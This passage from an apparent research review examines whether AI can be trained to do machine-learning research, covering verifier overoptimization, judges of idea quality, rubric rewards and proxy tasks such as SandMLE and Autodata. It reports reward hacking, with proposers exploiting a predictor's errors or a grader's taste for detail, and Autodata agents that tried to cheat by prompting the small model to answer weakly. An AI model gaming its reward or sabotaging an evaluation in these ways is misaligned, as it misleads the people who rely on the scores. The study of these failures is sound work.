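LM2LM cost $56,100 in total, including $16,100 for training the proposer. The 300 experiments behind the other methods cost $60,000. Comparing LM2LM with the $16 million estimate exaggerates the savings, because its real experiments took about 14 GPU-hours on average, not the 45 assumed in the estimate. At 14 GPU-hours each, running all 24,600 proposals would have cost about $4.8 million, still more than 80 times as much as LM2LM.

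### Training without real checks

To find out what the later experiments contributed, Lin and colleagues trained another proposer with the original 100 records throughout. They extended the training of both versions to 128 steps, adding a fourth round of experiments for LM2LM. At several points they ran proposals from each version and checked how often GPT-6 Sol had correctly predicted which of two proposals was better, where chance is 0.5.

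With the original records, this accuracy fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128. With updated records, it was still 0.61 at step 128. The two proposers were suggesting different things by then, which could explain part of the difference, so Lin and colleagues also ranked the same LM2LM proposals with both sets of records. The accuracy was 0.44 with the original records and 0.61 with the updated ones.

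Overoptimization can push the predictor's accuracy below chance. Ideas that the predictor overrates become common, and the predictor keeps ranking them above better ones, like a verifier with a negative J. By step 128, 55% of the proposals that the unchecked version reinforced were worse than their group's average.

A change to the number of tokens NanoChat's optimizer processes before each update shows how this happened. The original records included no test of this change. GPT-6 Sol gave it rewards between 0.7 and 1.25, but the real results were worth about −1.46. At first, about 30% of the NanoChat proposals in both versions included the change. In the unchecked version, this share rose to 79% by step 64.

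In LM2LM, the first round of experiments included seven proposals with this change, and five of them made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol then gave the change a reward of about −1.66. The change's share of proposals kept rising for a few steps, to 45%, then fell to 8% by step 64. At step 96, LM2LM's average gain on new NanoChat tasks was −1.89, compared with −10.84 for the unchecked version. The real checks prevented most of the damage but did not produce a proposer that could improve NanoChat.

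Choosing experiments at random worked less well. The first random batch did not test the NanoChat change, so GPT-6 Sol kept rewarding it until the second batch, after step 40. The change's share peaked at 80% at step 48, then fell. The first batch also included a replacement for part of the attention mechanism that happened to help one OLMo-3 task. Because of that result, GPT-6 Sol began to reward the replacement, which eventually appeared in 53% of the proposals for new OLMo-3 tasks, where it made results worse on average. The autoregressive average with random checks was 10.84.

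A version that started with 200 records and never updated them averaged 14.76 at step 96, better than every baseline and not far below LM2LM's 17.06. So at that stage the updates had added less than you might expect from the fall in ranking accuracy. Lin and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated training runs, so it is hard to know whether a difference of two or three points is meaningful.

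Running only the highest-rated proposals also means that a good idea is unlikely to be tested if GPT-6 Sol wrongly gives it a low score. Training then makes the proposer less likely to suggest that idea again. The experiments therefore correct scores that are too high much better than scores that are too low.

### Training on the experiments that succeeded

The study's closest equivalent to expert iteration did badly. Lin and colleagues kept the 114 of 300 experiments with positive measured gains and fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to imitate those proposals. The model's average fell from −7.94 to −22.95 on autoregressive tasks and rose slightly, from −4.18 to −3.72, on diffusion tasks.

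A slightly smaller share of the fine-tuned model's autoregressive proposals were harmful (66.5%, compared with 70.4% for the original model), but some of them were much worse. About three quarters of the fall in the average comes from NanoChat, where the gain dropped from −11.28 to −50.55. The gain on Qwen3 hardly changed.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples are too few for direct fine-tuning. Only 76 of the 114 successes were for autoregressive models, and those were spread over four families, whereas theorem provers train on thousands or millions of proofs. Fine-tuning on all 300 experiments, including the failures, also made the autoregressive average worse. The amount of data mattered even when Qwen3.8-27B read the records without fine-tuning, since 100 records barely helped (−7.64) but 300 raised its average to 4.04.

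That last figure is also evidence that the method matters, because the same 300 records helped in the prompt but did harm as training examples. A model that reads the records in its prompt can see which changes failed and on which tasks. Training on the successes discards the failures and treats a tiny gain, which may be luck, the same as a large one. It also teaches the model to repeat changes that worked on one task but may do harm on another.

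The test also differed from expert iteration in two ways. The successful proposals came from a library of known techniques rather than the model's own attempts, so training pushed the model towards someone else's choices instead of the best of its own. There was also only one round, with no new attempts by the improved model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that expert iteration would fail in machine learning research. Scarce data and the method probably both contributed to the result, and separating their effects would require the same training on much larger sets of the model's own successful proposals. If 38% of experiments succeeded, as they did here, collecting 10,000 successes would take about 26,000 experiments and cost over $5 million.

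## Can judges and reward models tell good research ideas from bad ones?

An experiment could check a predicted benchmark score. Researchers also want ideas to be new, important and sound, which no single experiment can settle. People judge these qualities by reading a proposal or a paper, so a self-training loop that rewards them needs either human judges or a model that imitates them as its verifier.

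### Expert ratings before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested how experts rate ideas from written proposals alone. They asked 49 researchers to propose new ways of prompting language models, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Then 79 reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, but the overall scores were about the same (4.85 and 4.68). The comparison probably favors the model a little, because most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot and on average placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

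When the researchers split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group put near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, agreed 71.9% of the time. A proposal's overall score correlated strongly with its scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

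Language models did no better. When the agent's ranking program compared pairs of ICLR submissions rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. On the new ideas, it agreed with the reviewers only 53.3% of the time.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 of the model's to 43 researchers to carry out. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 experts scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

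| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas dropped significantly more in score than the human ideas on all four measures. It is less certain that the model's ideas ended up worse, because with only 43 projects the differences in final scores could be due to chance.

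An idea's overall score before execution predicted very little about its score afterward, with a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. Noisy reviews at both stages would make even a real link look weak, but a training program would have to use equally noisy ratings.

Si and colleagues read the reviews to find out why the scores fell. At the first stage, reviewers often assumed the method would work. Once they could read a paper, they noticed poor results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the model's ideas had also included plans for studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the result.

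All the ideas were about prompting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now, so ideas from current models may hold up better. The finding about experts depends less on the model, since their ratings barely predicted how the human ideas turned out either.

### Learning from reviews and citations

Instead of asking experts to rate new ideas, a judge could learn from the later fate of published ones. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, built a benchmark of 3,056 comparisons from three sources:

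- Peer review supplies pairs of submissions to the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, one accepted and one rejected. Both come from the same research area, and their average review scores differ by at least 0.5.
- Citations supply pairs of similar papers that came out within three months of each other. The better one has at least 30 citations and gathers them at least twice as fast.
- Expert choice supplies 100 pairs in which two researchers picked the better idea. Half of these set a human idea against a model's, and half compare two models' ideas.

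For the first two, a language model turns each paper into a short proposal with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan. The model leaves out the results and replaces any names the authors invented.

Xin and colleagues tested 23 existing evaluators, including general reward models meant for chatbot answers, language models prompted to act as reviewers, and SciJudge. SciJudge, from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), was trained to predict which of two papers gets more citations.

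Xin and colleagues also trained their own reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs, most of them from earlier papers. It gives each idea a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead means 73%. The table shows how often each evaluator picked the better idea. IdeaReward's row is for the version based on Qwen3-8B.

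| Evaluator | Peer review | Citations | Human against model | Model against model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general reward models | 48–52% | 44–51% | 8–41% | 43–78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% | 91% |
| SciJudge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% | 52% |
| IdeaReward | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% | 94% |

The best existing evaluators reached 62.8% accuracy on peer review and 60.6% on citations, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. IdeaReward is clearly better, though it still gets about one in three peer-review pairs wrong.

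If scores and quality both follow a normal distribution, IdeaReward's 67.8% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, so its top choice out of many would offer about half the gain of the best idea. The best existing evaluator's correlation is about 0.39. Both estimates are optimistic because the benchmark leaves out the closest pairs. Most of the existing evaluators could separate the worst submissions from ordinary rejected ones but had trouble ranking the better ideas, which a verifier must be able to do when the proposer is already fairly good.

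In Tong and colleagues' own tests, the best version of SciJudge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of pairs and the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5% of ICLR pairs. SciJudge normally reads abstracts, which usually report results, whereas Xin and colleagues' proposals leave the results out. The tests differ in several other ways too, but part of SciJudge's apparent skill at judging ideas may have been an ability to recognize which experiments worked.

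### Do paper outcomes measure the quality of ideas?

Acceptance decisions and citations reflect the whole paper, not only its idea. Reviewers may reject a good idea because of careless experiments, and a mediocre one may collect citations because it came with useful software. To see how much this matters, Xin and colleagues had two researchers rank the proposals in 200 cases without seeing the outcomes. The researchers' first choice matched the paper with the best outcome in 84.5% of cases.

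The two researchers matched the conference's decision in 88% of the peer-review pairs, which is surprisingly high given that they had read only a proposal. In a NeurIPS experiment that *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* cites, separate groups of reviewers with the full papers agreed only about 66% of the time, on a somewhat different measure. The 88% figure is also hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlations in the execution study.

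Hindsight may explain part of the difference. A proposal extracted from a finished paper describes the final method, without whatever failed along the way, while a real proposal is written before anyone knows what will fail. The researchers may also have recognised some of the papers. One proposal in the benchmark describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 57,000 examples with a stripped-down form of PPO. The paper behind it had 503 citations, so a specialist could probably identify it from that description.

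The 84.5% figure is therefore good evidence that the labels match what two informed readers prefer, but weaker evidence that the labels or the readers can predict which ideas will work.

### Quality or style?

The scores in the table differ most on comparisons between human and model ideas. General reward models scored between 8% and 41%, below chance, because they tend to give higher scores to text written by language models. IdeaReward scored 98%, and a second version based on Llama scored 100%.

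This high score is suspicious because the experts apparently preferred the human idea in most of these pairs, so a program that only recognised human writing would also do very well. IdeaReward could have learned this shortcut, because its training data included 826 pairs in which the human idea counted as better by default, without anyone comparing the two.

Xin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 60 pairs in which the model's idea was better. They took weak human ideas, from papers with no citations or very poor reviews, and checked by hand that the model's idea on the same question was stronger. A program that always chose the human idea would score zero. The two versions of IdeaReward scored 71.6% and 76.7%, so they recognise more than authorship. But their scores were over 20 points lower than in the original test, which suggests that authorship, or a style that goes with it,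 had helped them there. The new pairs may also have been harder for other reasons.

Simpler shortcuts explain little. Choosing the longer proposal gave 50.1% on the peer-review pairs, and choosing the one that mentioned more baselines gave 57.0%.

In a self-training loop, a model writes all the candidates, so there are no human ideas to recognise. The proposer could learn to imitate whatever IdeaReward associates with human authors and raise its score without improving its ideas.

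How well IdeaReward ranks one model's ideas matters more for a training loop, and its advantage at this is less certain. Xin and colleagues had models write seven ideas for each of 60 topics and had several evaluators choose the best. Nobody carried out the chosen ideas, but two experts compared them. They preferred IdeaReward's choice to GPT-5.5's on 19 topics and GPT-5.5's on 11, with 30 ties. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. IdeaReward's advantage over a general reward model was much clearer, at 31 topics to 7.

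### Judging whether an idea is new

In a test by Xin and colleagues, four evaluators often called published ideas novel, even though novelty looks like the easiest of these qualities to check because an evaluator can search for earlier work. The researchers disguised 50 papers from 2025 as new proposals, and three of the evaluators could search for the originals. Error rates ranged from 42% to 100%.

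| Evaluator with search | Found the original paper |
|---|---|
| InnoEval (web search) | 14% |
| ARIS (web search) | 48% |
| Intern-Atlas (a database of papers and methods) | 80% |

ARIS had the lowest error rate. Intern-Atlas found the most originals but still rated all 50 ideas as novel, so an evaluator can evidently find the right paper and fail to recognize that it contains the same idea.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests, language models received the related papers along with each idea, so they did not need to search. They still avoided the verdict "not novel" and tended to claim some new aspect even when there was none. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that search helped little, if at all, and could mislead a judge in either direction. In one case, a judge without search correctly described an idea as a combination of known parts, but after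 reading the search results, it called the idea new compared with those papers. In another, the retrieved papers led a judge to dismiss an idea it had correctly rated as novel, although nothing in them contradicted that rating.

A single earlier paper can prove that an idea is old, but an evaluator can only conclude that an idea is new after failing to find such a paper. The search may find nothing because the idea is new or because the search was poor. A proposer trained on these verdicts could therefore earn a high reward by describing old ideas in unusual words.

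Judges may also favour a model's idea of novelty over an expert's. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions written by models with those from real papers. The judges heavily favoured the models' questions, while experts in the field preferred the papers' questions because they were broader and less obvious. In the 2024 study, by contrast, experts also rated the model's ideas as more novel. One difference is that the human questions here came from finished papers, while researchers in the 2024 study came up with their ideas within a few days.

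*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help a model needs to arrive at an idea from a paper published after its training, instead of asking a judge whether the idea is new. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has read the paper, picks the answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability p, the hint counts as −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 30% counts as 1.74 bits.

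If the model picked its own answers at random according to its stated probabilities, it would pick the same ones with probability 2^(−K), where K is the total number of bits. Its chance of reaching the idea without hints is therefore at least 2^(−K). On 87 papers from May to September 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a median K of 69.9 bits. This guarantees only a chance of about one in 10²¹, although the real chance could be far higher.

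A language model still has to decide whether the final idea matches the paper's, but this is much easier than judging novelty from scratch because the model has the paper's idea to compare with. Researchers can use the method to compare idea generators, but not to score an idea that nobody has published.

### Training a model to satisfy the judge

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. They used a language model to extract a research goal from each of 6,872 machine learning papers, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. One goal was to improve the instructions given to language models for using software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the method run without human help and include a way to determine when to stop revising.

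The plan writer, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans with the help of the rubric and a reference solution. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was:

reward = satisfied items ÷ all items − penalty

The penalty was 1 if the plan broke the format or exceeded 750 words, and 0 otherwise. Without a length limit, the plans had grown much longer, because a longer plan covers more items and language models tend to prefer long answers.

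Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans that a model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Their answers to more specific questions were less uniform.

| Question | Preferred the trained model's plan |
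|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The trained model wrote plans that were more thorough but also more complicated. The grader caused this by giving the plans increasingly high scores for efficiency, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, gave them increasingly low ones.

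The overall score showed overoptimization too. The grader's marks rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps Claude's marks stopped rising with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. They could choose it because a stronger model was available, and they note that a developer training the strongest model would need human experts instead.

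Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning, as it had in Lin and colleagues' experiments with LM2LM. In tests with a smaller model, fine-tuning on the reference solutions reduced the share of satisfied items from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.7%. The fine-tuned model copied the solutions' style but began to ignore explicit requirements. Claude marked these tests. When Claude and two other leading models voted on the plans the experts had compared, their agreement with the experts was 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

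Tong and colleagues used SciJudge as the reward for a model that proposes follow-up ideas to recent papers. For each paper, the model writes a group of ideas, SciJudge compares every pair, and an idea's reward is its share of wins. The average reward in a group is always one half, so the training reward can't show whether the ideas are improving.

Three other language models voted on the results, and the model trained with SciJudge beat its original version on 81.5% of papers. Training with an untrained judge achieved 73.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what SciJudge had learned from citations. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trained a proposer against a learned measure of impact and used an evaluator's verdicts to measure success. *EvoIdeator* (2026) has its judge score each item on a checklist separately, to try to keep good writing from compensating for a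 plan that won't work.

None of the evidence for these gains comes from carrying out the ideas. Goel and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because experts judged the plans, but those experts were predicting results, as the reviewers in the execution study had. The trained plans also did worst on feasibility, which reviewers of proposals tend to overlook.

To test ideas directly in the execution study, Si and colleagues paid each researcher $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea, excluding reviews and computing. At that rate, testing plans from the trained and untrained models for 50 goals would cost about $270,000. Using such tests as the reward would cost nearly $150 million for one pass through Goel and colleagues' 6,872 goals, because their program samples eight plans per goal and would need about 55,000 projects.

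## Can open-ended research be turned into tasks that a program can score?

Carrying out every research idea takes too many resources for a training loop, but developers can train on a proxy task instead, a smaller problem with an automatic score that stands in for the research goal. The nanoGPT and GRPO environments are examples. A proxy task is useful for training if its score is hard to game and candidates that score well also do well on the research goal.

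### How to build a proxy task

Whoever builds a proxy task has to settle in advance most of what a researcher would decide along the way. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, built nine tasks around a program that trains a small language model. One of them has these fixed parts:

- The question is how small the model can be while still predicting text about as well as before.
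- The baseline is a working program whose model has 50.3 million parameters.
- The data is a pool of about 631 million tokens, with separate text for evaluation.
- The budget is 100 experiments, each with up to ten minutes of training on one A100 chip.
- The metric is the number of parameters. A model counts only if it needs fewer than 1.05 bits to encode each byte of the evaluation text and stays within limits on computing and memory.

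A whole search takes less than 17 hours of training time. The best search with Claude Opus 5 reduced the model to 13.2 million parameters.

The quality limit matters as much as the metric. In a shorter search with a limit of 1.05 bits per byte, the smallest model Chen and colleagues found had 18.9 million parameters. When they loosened the limit to 2.0, the same method found a model with 0.69 million parameters, but that model needed almost twice as many bits per byte. A proposer trained on the looser version would learn to design tiny models that are bad at predicting text.

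The agent must also be unable to change the evaluation. In this benchmark, a separate program measures every result and picks the best one that qualifies, regardless of which version the agent kept.

The scoring program needs testing too. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks in a video game engine, uses two basic controls. The reference solution must pass every test, and the unfinished starting project must compile but fail on the missing features. The paper notes that a failure caused by a broken test environment doesn't count, because it can't be used to judge the tests.

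A scoring program can pass both controls and still accept poor work. *AfterVibe* (2026) examined 72 programming tasks whose tests accepted the correct code. None of the tests accepted the starting code, and only 1 in 70 accepted code written for a different task. But about 47% accepted a degraded version of the correct code.

Tests can also be too strict. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark for engineering software, therefore checks that alternative valid solutions pass. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in its own scoring programs, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. One fault became apparent when three models produced the same currency figures, which differed from the reference answer. The reference program used a scale factor that the task description didn't define. Running the reference solution couldn't have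 exposed this, because the same program had generated the expected answers.

### SandMLE

Even ten-minute experiments are slow for reinforcement learning, which needs thousands of attempts with several experiments in each. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, describe SandMLE, a system from Meta that makes the experiments much shorter. They noticed that in data science competitions, most of the running time depends on dataset size. The 60 MLE-bench competitions they started from average 4.09 million examples each. Cutting down the original datasets would have changed the test sets and made the human leaderboards useless for comparison, so they had language models invent new competitions with 50 to 200 examples each.

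1. One model reduces a competition to its structure, moves it to a new subject and adds a difficulty. For example, it turned a competition on recognising animals in photos into one on classifying road damage in photos with motion blur. It also invents a hidden rule that determines the correct labels.
2. A second model writes a program that generates the data, applies the rule and tries several simple methods. Their scores set the thresholds for a median result and for bronze, silver and gold medals.
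3. A third model writes the scoring program, which compares submissions with the hidden answers.
4. A fourth model writes the task description.

The system discards a task if its programs keep crashing or its thresholds are in the wrong order, for example if silver is harder to reach than gold. Of 1,200 initial tasks, 912 survived, and Zhou and colleagues used 848 for training. These checks remove broken tasks but not trivial or unrealistic ones. Zhou and colleagues also had four models of known ability compete on 64 of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet won 92.9% of its comparisons and GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, won 25.5%, so the tasks measure some real skill.

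The average run took 196 seconds on the original competitions and 14 seconds on the synthetic ones. Training used 100 updates, each with 16 tasks and four attempts per task, for a total of 6,400 attempts of up to 20 turns each. If every attempt used all 20 turns and every turn ran a program, training would take about 7,000 hours of computing on the original competitions and about 500 on the synthetic ones.

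The reward gives partial credit. An attempt earns up to 0.1 for following the required format and 0.3 for a valid submission, then another 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 for reaching bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. A properly formatted submission that reaches silver therefore earns 0.9. Without the intermediate rewards, the attempts within most groups would get nearly equal scores, and GRPO would have little to learn from.

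Zhou and colleagues tested the trained models on 22 full-size competitions not used to create the tasks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on Claude 4.5 Sonnet's work on the 60 original competitions. The table shows how many of the 22 competitions each version won a medal in.

| Model | Before training | After imitating Claude | After SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
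| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues report these results as improvements of 20% to 67% over imitation, which amounts to one or two competitions per model. Differences that small could easily be luck, although all three are in the same direction. When they trained the 30B model with a reward only for format and gold medals, it won medals in three competitions, no more than before training.

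They also tested the two larger models on 62 other competitions, using two agent programs, and scored each entry by the share of human competitors it beat. The average score rose in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 9.4 points, but the trained models also submitted valid entries more often. If the reported averages count failed entries as zero, the average among valid entries rose in only one comparison and fell in the other three. Some of the additional valid entries may have been in harder competitions, which would lower that average, but much of what the models learned was probably how to finish with a working submission. They may have learned less about choosing good methods, which is hard to practise on 150 examples that follow an artificial rule.

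### Machine learning theory in Lean

The mathematical theory of machine learning doesn't need a proxy score, because Lean can check its proofs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FormalML*, collected 4,937 Lean problems from optimization and probability theory. One of the theorems behind them concerns gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. It says that if a function is smooth and the step size a is small enough, each step lowers the function by at least a certain amount:

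f(x − a∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − (a/2) × ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which points in the direction where f rises fastest.

A program gets many problems from each theorem by recording Lean's tactic state before and after one or a few lines of a human proof, then turning the step between the two states into a separate theorem. The human proof shows that each step is possible, so none of the problems are false. STP, the self-play system, was the best existing prover in the tests, solving 27.0% of the problems in one attempt and 63.2% in 32 attempts.

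Yang, Zhang and colleagues then ran one round of expert iteration. They extracted 88,174 training problems from five other Lean libraries, had two provers attempt eight proofs of each, and trained the provers on the correct ones. This raised the provers' success rate on a single attempt by about 20%.

Expert iteration therefore works for this part of machine learning much as it does for the rest of mathematics, but most machine learning research isn't about theorems. A proof about gradient descent on smooth functions can't show whether a new optimizer will train a better language model, so researchers still have to run an experiment to find out.

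### Questions that separate strong and weak models

Many research questions have no formal statement and no obvious metric. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) selects questions that a large model answers much better than a small one. A language model reads a computer science paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a marking scheme. A small model with 4 billion parameters and a large one with 397 billion each answer three times, and a judge marks their answers. The system keeps the question if the large model averages at least 65%, the small one averages below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise, the model that wrote the question gets feedback and tries again.

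The two models scored almost the same on questions written in a single try, 69.6% and 67.7%, but scored 77.2% and 45.8% on questions that met the criterion. Finding such a question took 6.6 rounds on average, and most of the rejected ones were too easy. The system produced 2,800 questions that met the criterion from more than 10,000 papers, and 1,300 of them passed a final quality check.

Training on these questions raised the small model's score on new ones of the same kind from 36.6% to 63.2%, while training on an equal number of single-try questions raised it to only 50.0%. The same judge scored answers in training and in the test, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. A version for legal questions gives stronger evidence because Kulikov and colleagues tested it on an outside benchmark with a different judge, GPT-5. The trained small model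 scored 44.1%, compared with 40.4% for the untrained large one. The single-try legal questions had been too hard, and the system improved them by making them easier.

The criterion selects difficult questions, which aren't necessarily important. Meta's blog post on the project, *Autodata*, reports that some questions depended on specific experimental numbers from a paper rather than on more general reasoning. Some agents also tried to cheat by changing the small model's prompt to tell it to be weak. A more basic limit is that the system rejects any question the large model can't answer, which would include most open research problems.

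### Combining several graders

If no single score captures quality, a task can combine several. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did this for web design, where quality also depends partly on taste. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four layers of automatic graders:

- Basic checks confirm that the page builds and displays without errors. A page that fails any of them gets no reward.
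- Measurements of the displayed page cover properties such as text contrast and spacing.
- Language models mark the page against a list of criteria.
- A language model compares the page with other attempts at the same task.

The fifth layer is a panel of designers. Their opinions determine which measurements and criteria can enter the reward, but are never part of the reward themselves. To qualify, a grader must agree with the designers about which page is better in at least 85% of pairs. In at least 90% of cases, its score must fall when someone adds a defect to a page and recover when the defect is repaired. It can score a page built to trick it above a better page in at most 20% of cases, and it must give consistent scores when run repeatedly on the same page.

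Only 7 of 16 measurements and 6 of 10 marking criteria qualified. Most of those that qualified follow explicit rules, such as standards for text contrast. Most measures of overall composition failed, as did the criteria for wording and craft.

The graders run outside the model's working environment, and the model sees only a rough version of some of their checks. Choubey and colleagues also track a control score, which comes from designers or from a judge that isn't used in training. If the language models' scores for one type of task keep rising while the control score stays flat or falls, the program suspends that type until a person reviews it.

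On new types of task, designers preferred the trained model's page to the untrained model's in 60% of 400 comparisons (95% interval 55% to 65%). The reward for leaving the starting page unchanged was meant to be at most 0.4, but a later check found that three of the seven types of task gave more than that without a solution. In one, a page that worked only on desktop screens could score 0.48 because its buttons still worked. The trained model's pages also became slightly more alike, because no grader that rewarded distinctive design had qualified.

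The same approach would be harder to use in research because it relies on experts who can judge quality well. A designer can see whether a page looks good, but the experts in Si and colleagues' execution study could hardly predict from a proposal how the idea would turn out.

### How well do proxy scores predict the real goal?

Suppose the proxy score and the real goal are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy. Its expected advantage on the real goal is half that, about 1.25 standard deviations, and it has about an 8% chance of being worse than the average candidate.

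Trying more candidates is an inefficient way to improve this. The best of 10,000 on the proxy would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average on the proxy but only 1.9 on the goal. Testing the ten best of the original 100 at full scale and keeping the winner would give an expected result about 2.2 standard deviations above average on the goal, if the full-scale tests are accurate.

The measured correlation between small-model and large-model results depends on what the researchers vary. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small models to rank recipes for selecting training data. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation with results from larger models was below 0.75. Choosing the top few recipes this way could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25, over twice the improvement from Si and colleagues' entire nanoGPT search. Training the small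 models at much lower learning rates made their rankings more reliable.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between how hyperparameter settings performed on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and on one with 7 billion. But it compared only five settings, and a random ordering would have a 5 in 120 chance of matching at least that well. It also found that high learning rates could work well on the small model but cause overfitting on the large one.

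Some choices even help in one case and hurt in another. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million parameters for 10 categories and then with 22 million for 100 categories. Training on blends of two images lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first case and raised it by 0.77 in the second. The agent kept its old settings for the second case and rechecked them only after a person told it to.

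Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with training time. They took six programs that agents had developed in ten-minute runs and trained each for an hour. All six were ahead of the baseline after 30 minutes but behind it after 60, mainly because the agents had tuned the learning rate for short runs. In the programs whose schedules they describe, the rate had fallen to almost zero before the 30-minute mark.

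The ideas in these programs were more useful than the programs themselves. An agent that could choose and adapt ideas from all the earlier searches, with an hour of training per experiment, reduced the final score from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte without making the model larger. The comparison favours the new program because nobody had searched for improvements to the baseline at that training length. The result still suggests that a proposer should learn general ideas from short experiments and leave the exact settings to longer ones.

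Small experiments alone cannot establish that their results will hold at a larger scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes this point even though it cites successful predictions from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Someone has to run at least a few large experiments to check. *ArchPilot* (2025) builds such checks into the search. It scores most programs after one pass through 10% of the data, trains the promising ones in full, and uses those results to decide how much weight to give each quick measurement. In a training loop, the checks would have to continue as the proposer changes, as they did in LM2LM.

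### What has no score

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) took 100 tasks based on real research and sorted them by whether the goal was a quantity that a program could compute. Only 30 had such a goal, and these were all incremental improvements, corrections to a method, or extensions to a new setting. There was no computable goal in any task that involved reconciling conflicting results, explaining a mechanism, overturning a consensus or finding a scaling relation.

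A program could probably score some open-ended research. For example, a scaling relation predicts the results of larger experiments, so a program could test it on results that the agent hasn't seen. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) similarly removes a figure from a published paper and gives an agent an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce it. This method produced 242 training tasks from machine learning papers. But it treats the published figure as the correct answer, so an agent that rightly found a different result would appear to have failed.

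Surprising results are hard to score for the same reason. When a model's loss suddenly drops, the cause may be a discovery or a bug, and a metric chosen in advance gives both the same high score. A researcher has to think of another experiment to tell them apart, and the task's author can't supply a reference solution for a result nobody expected.

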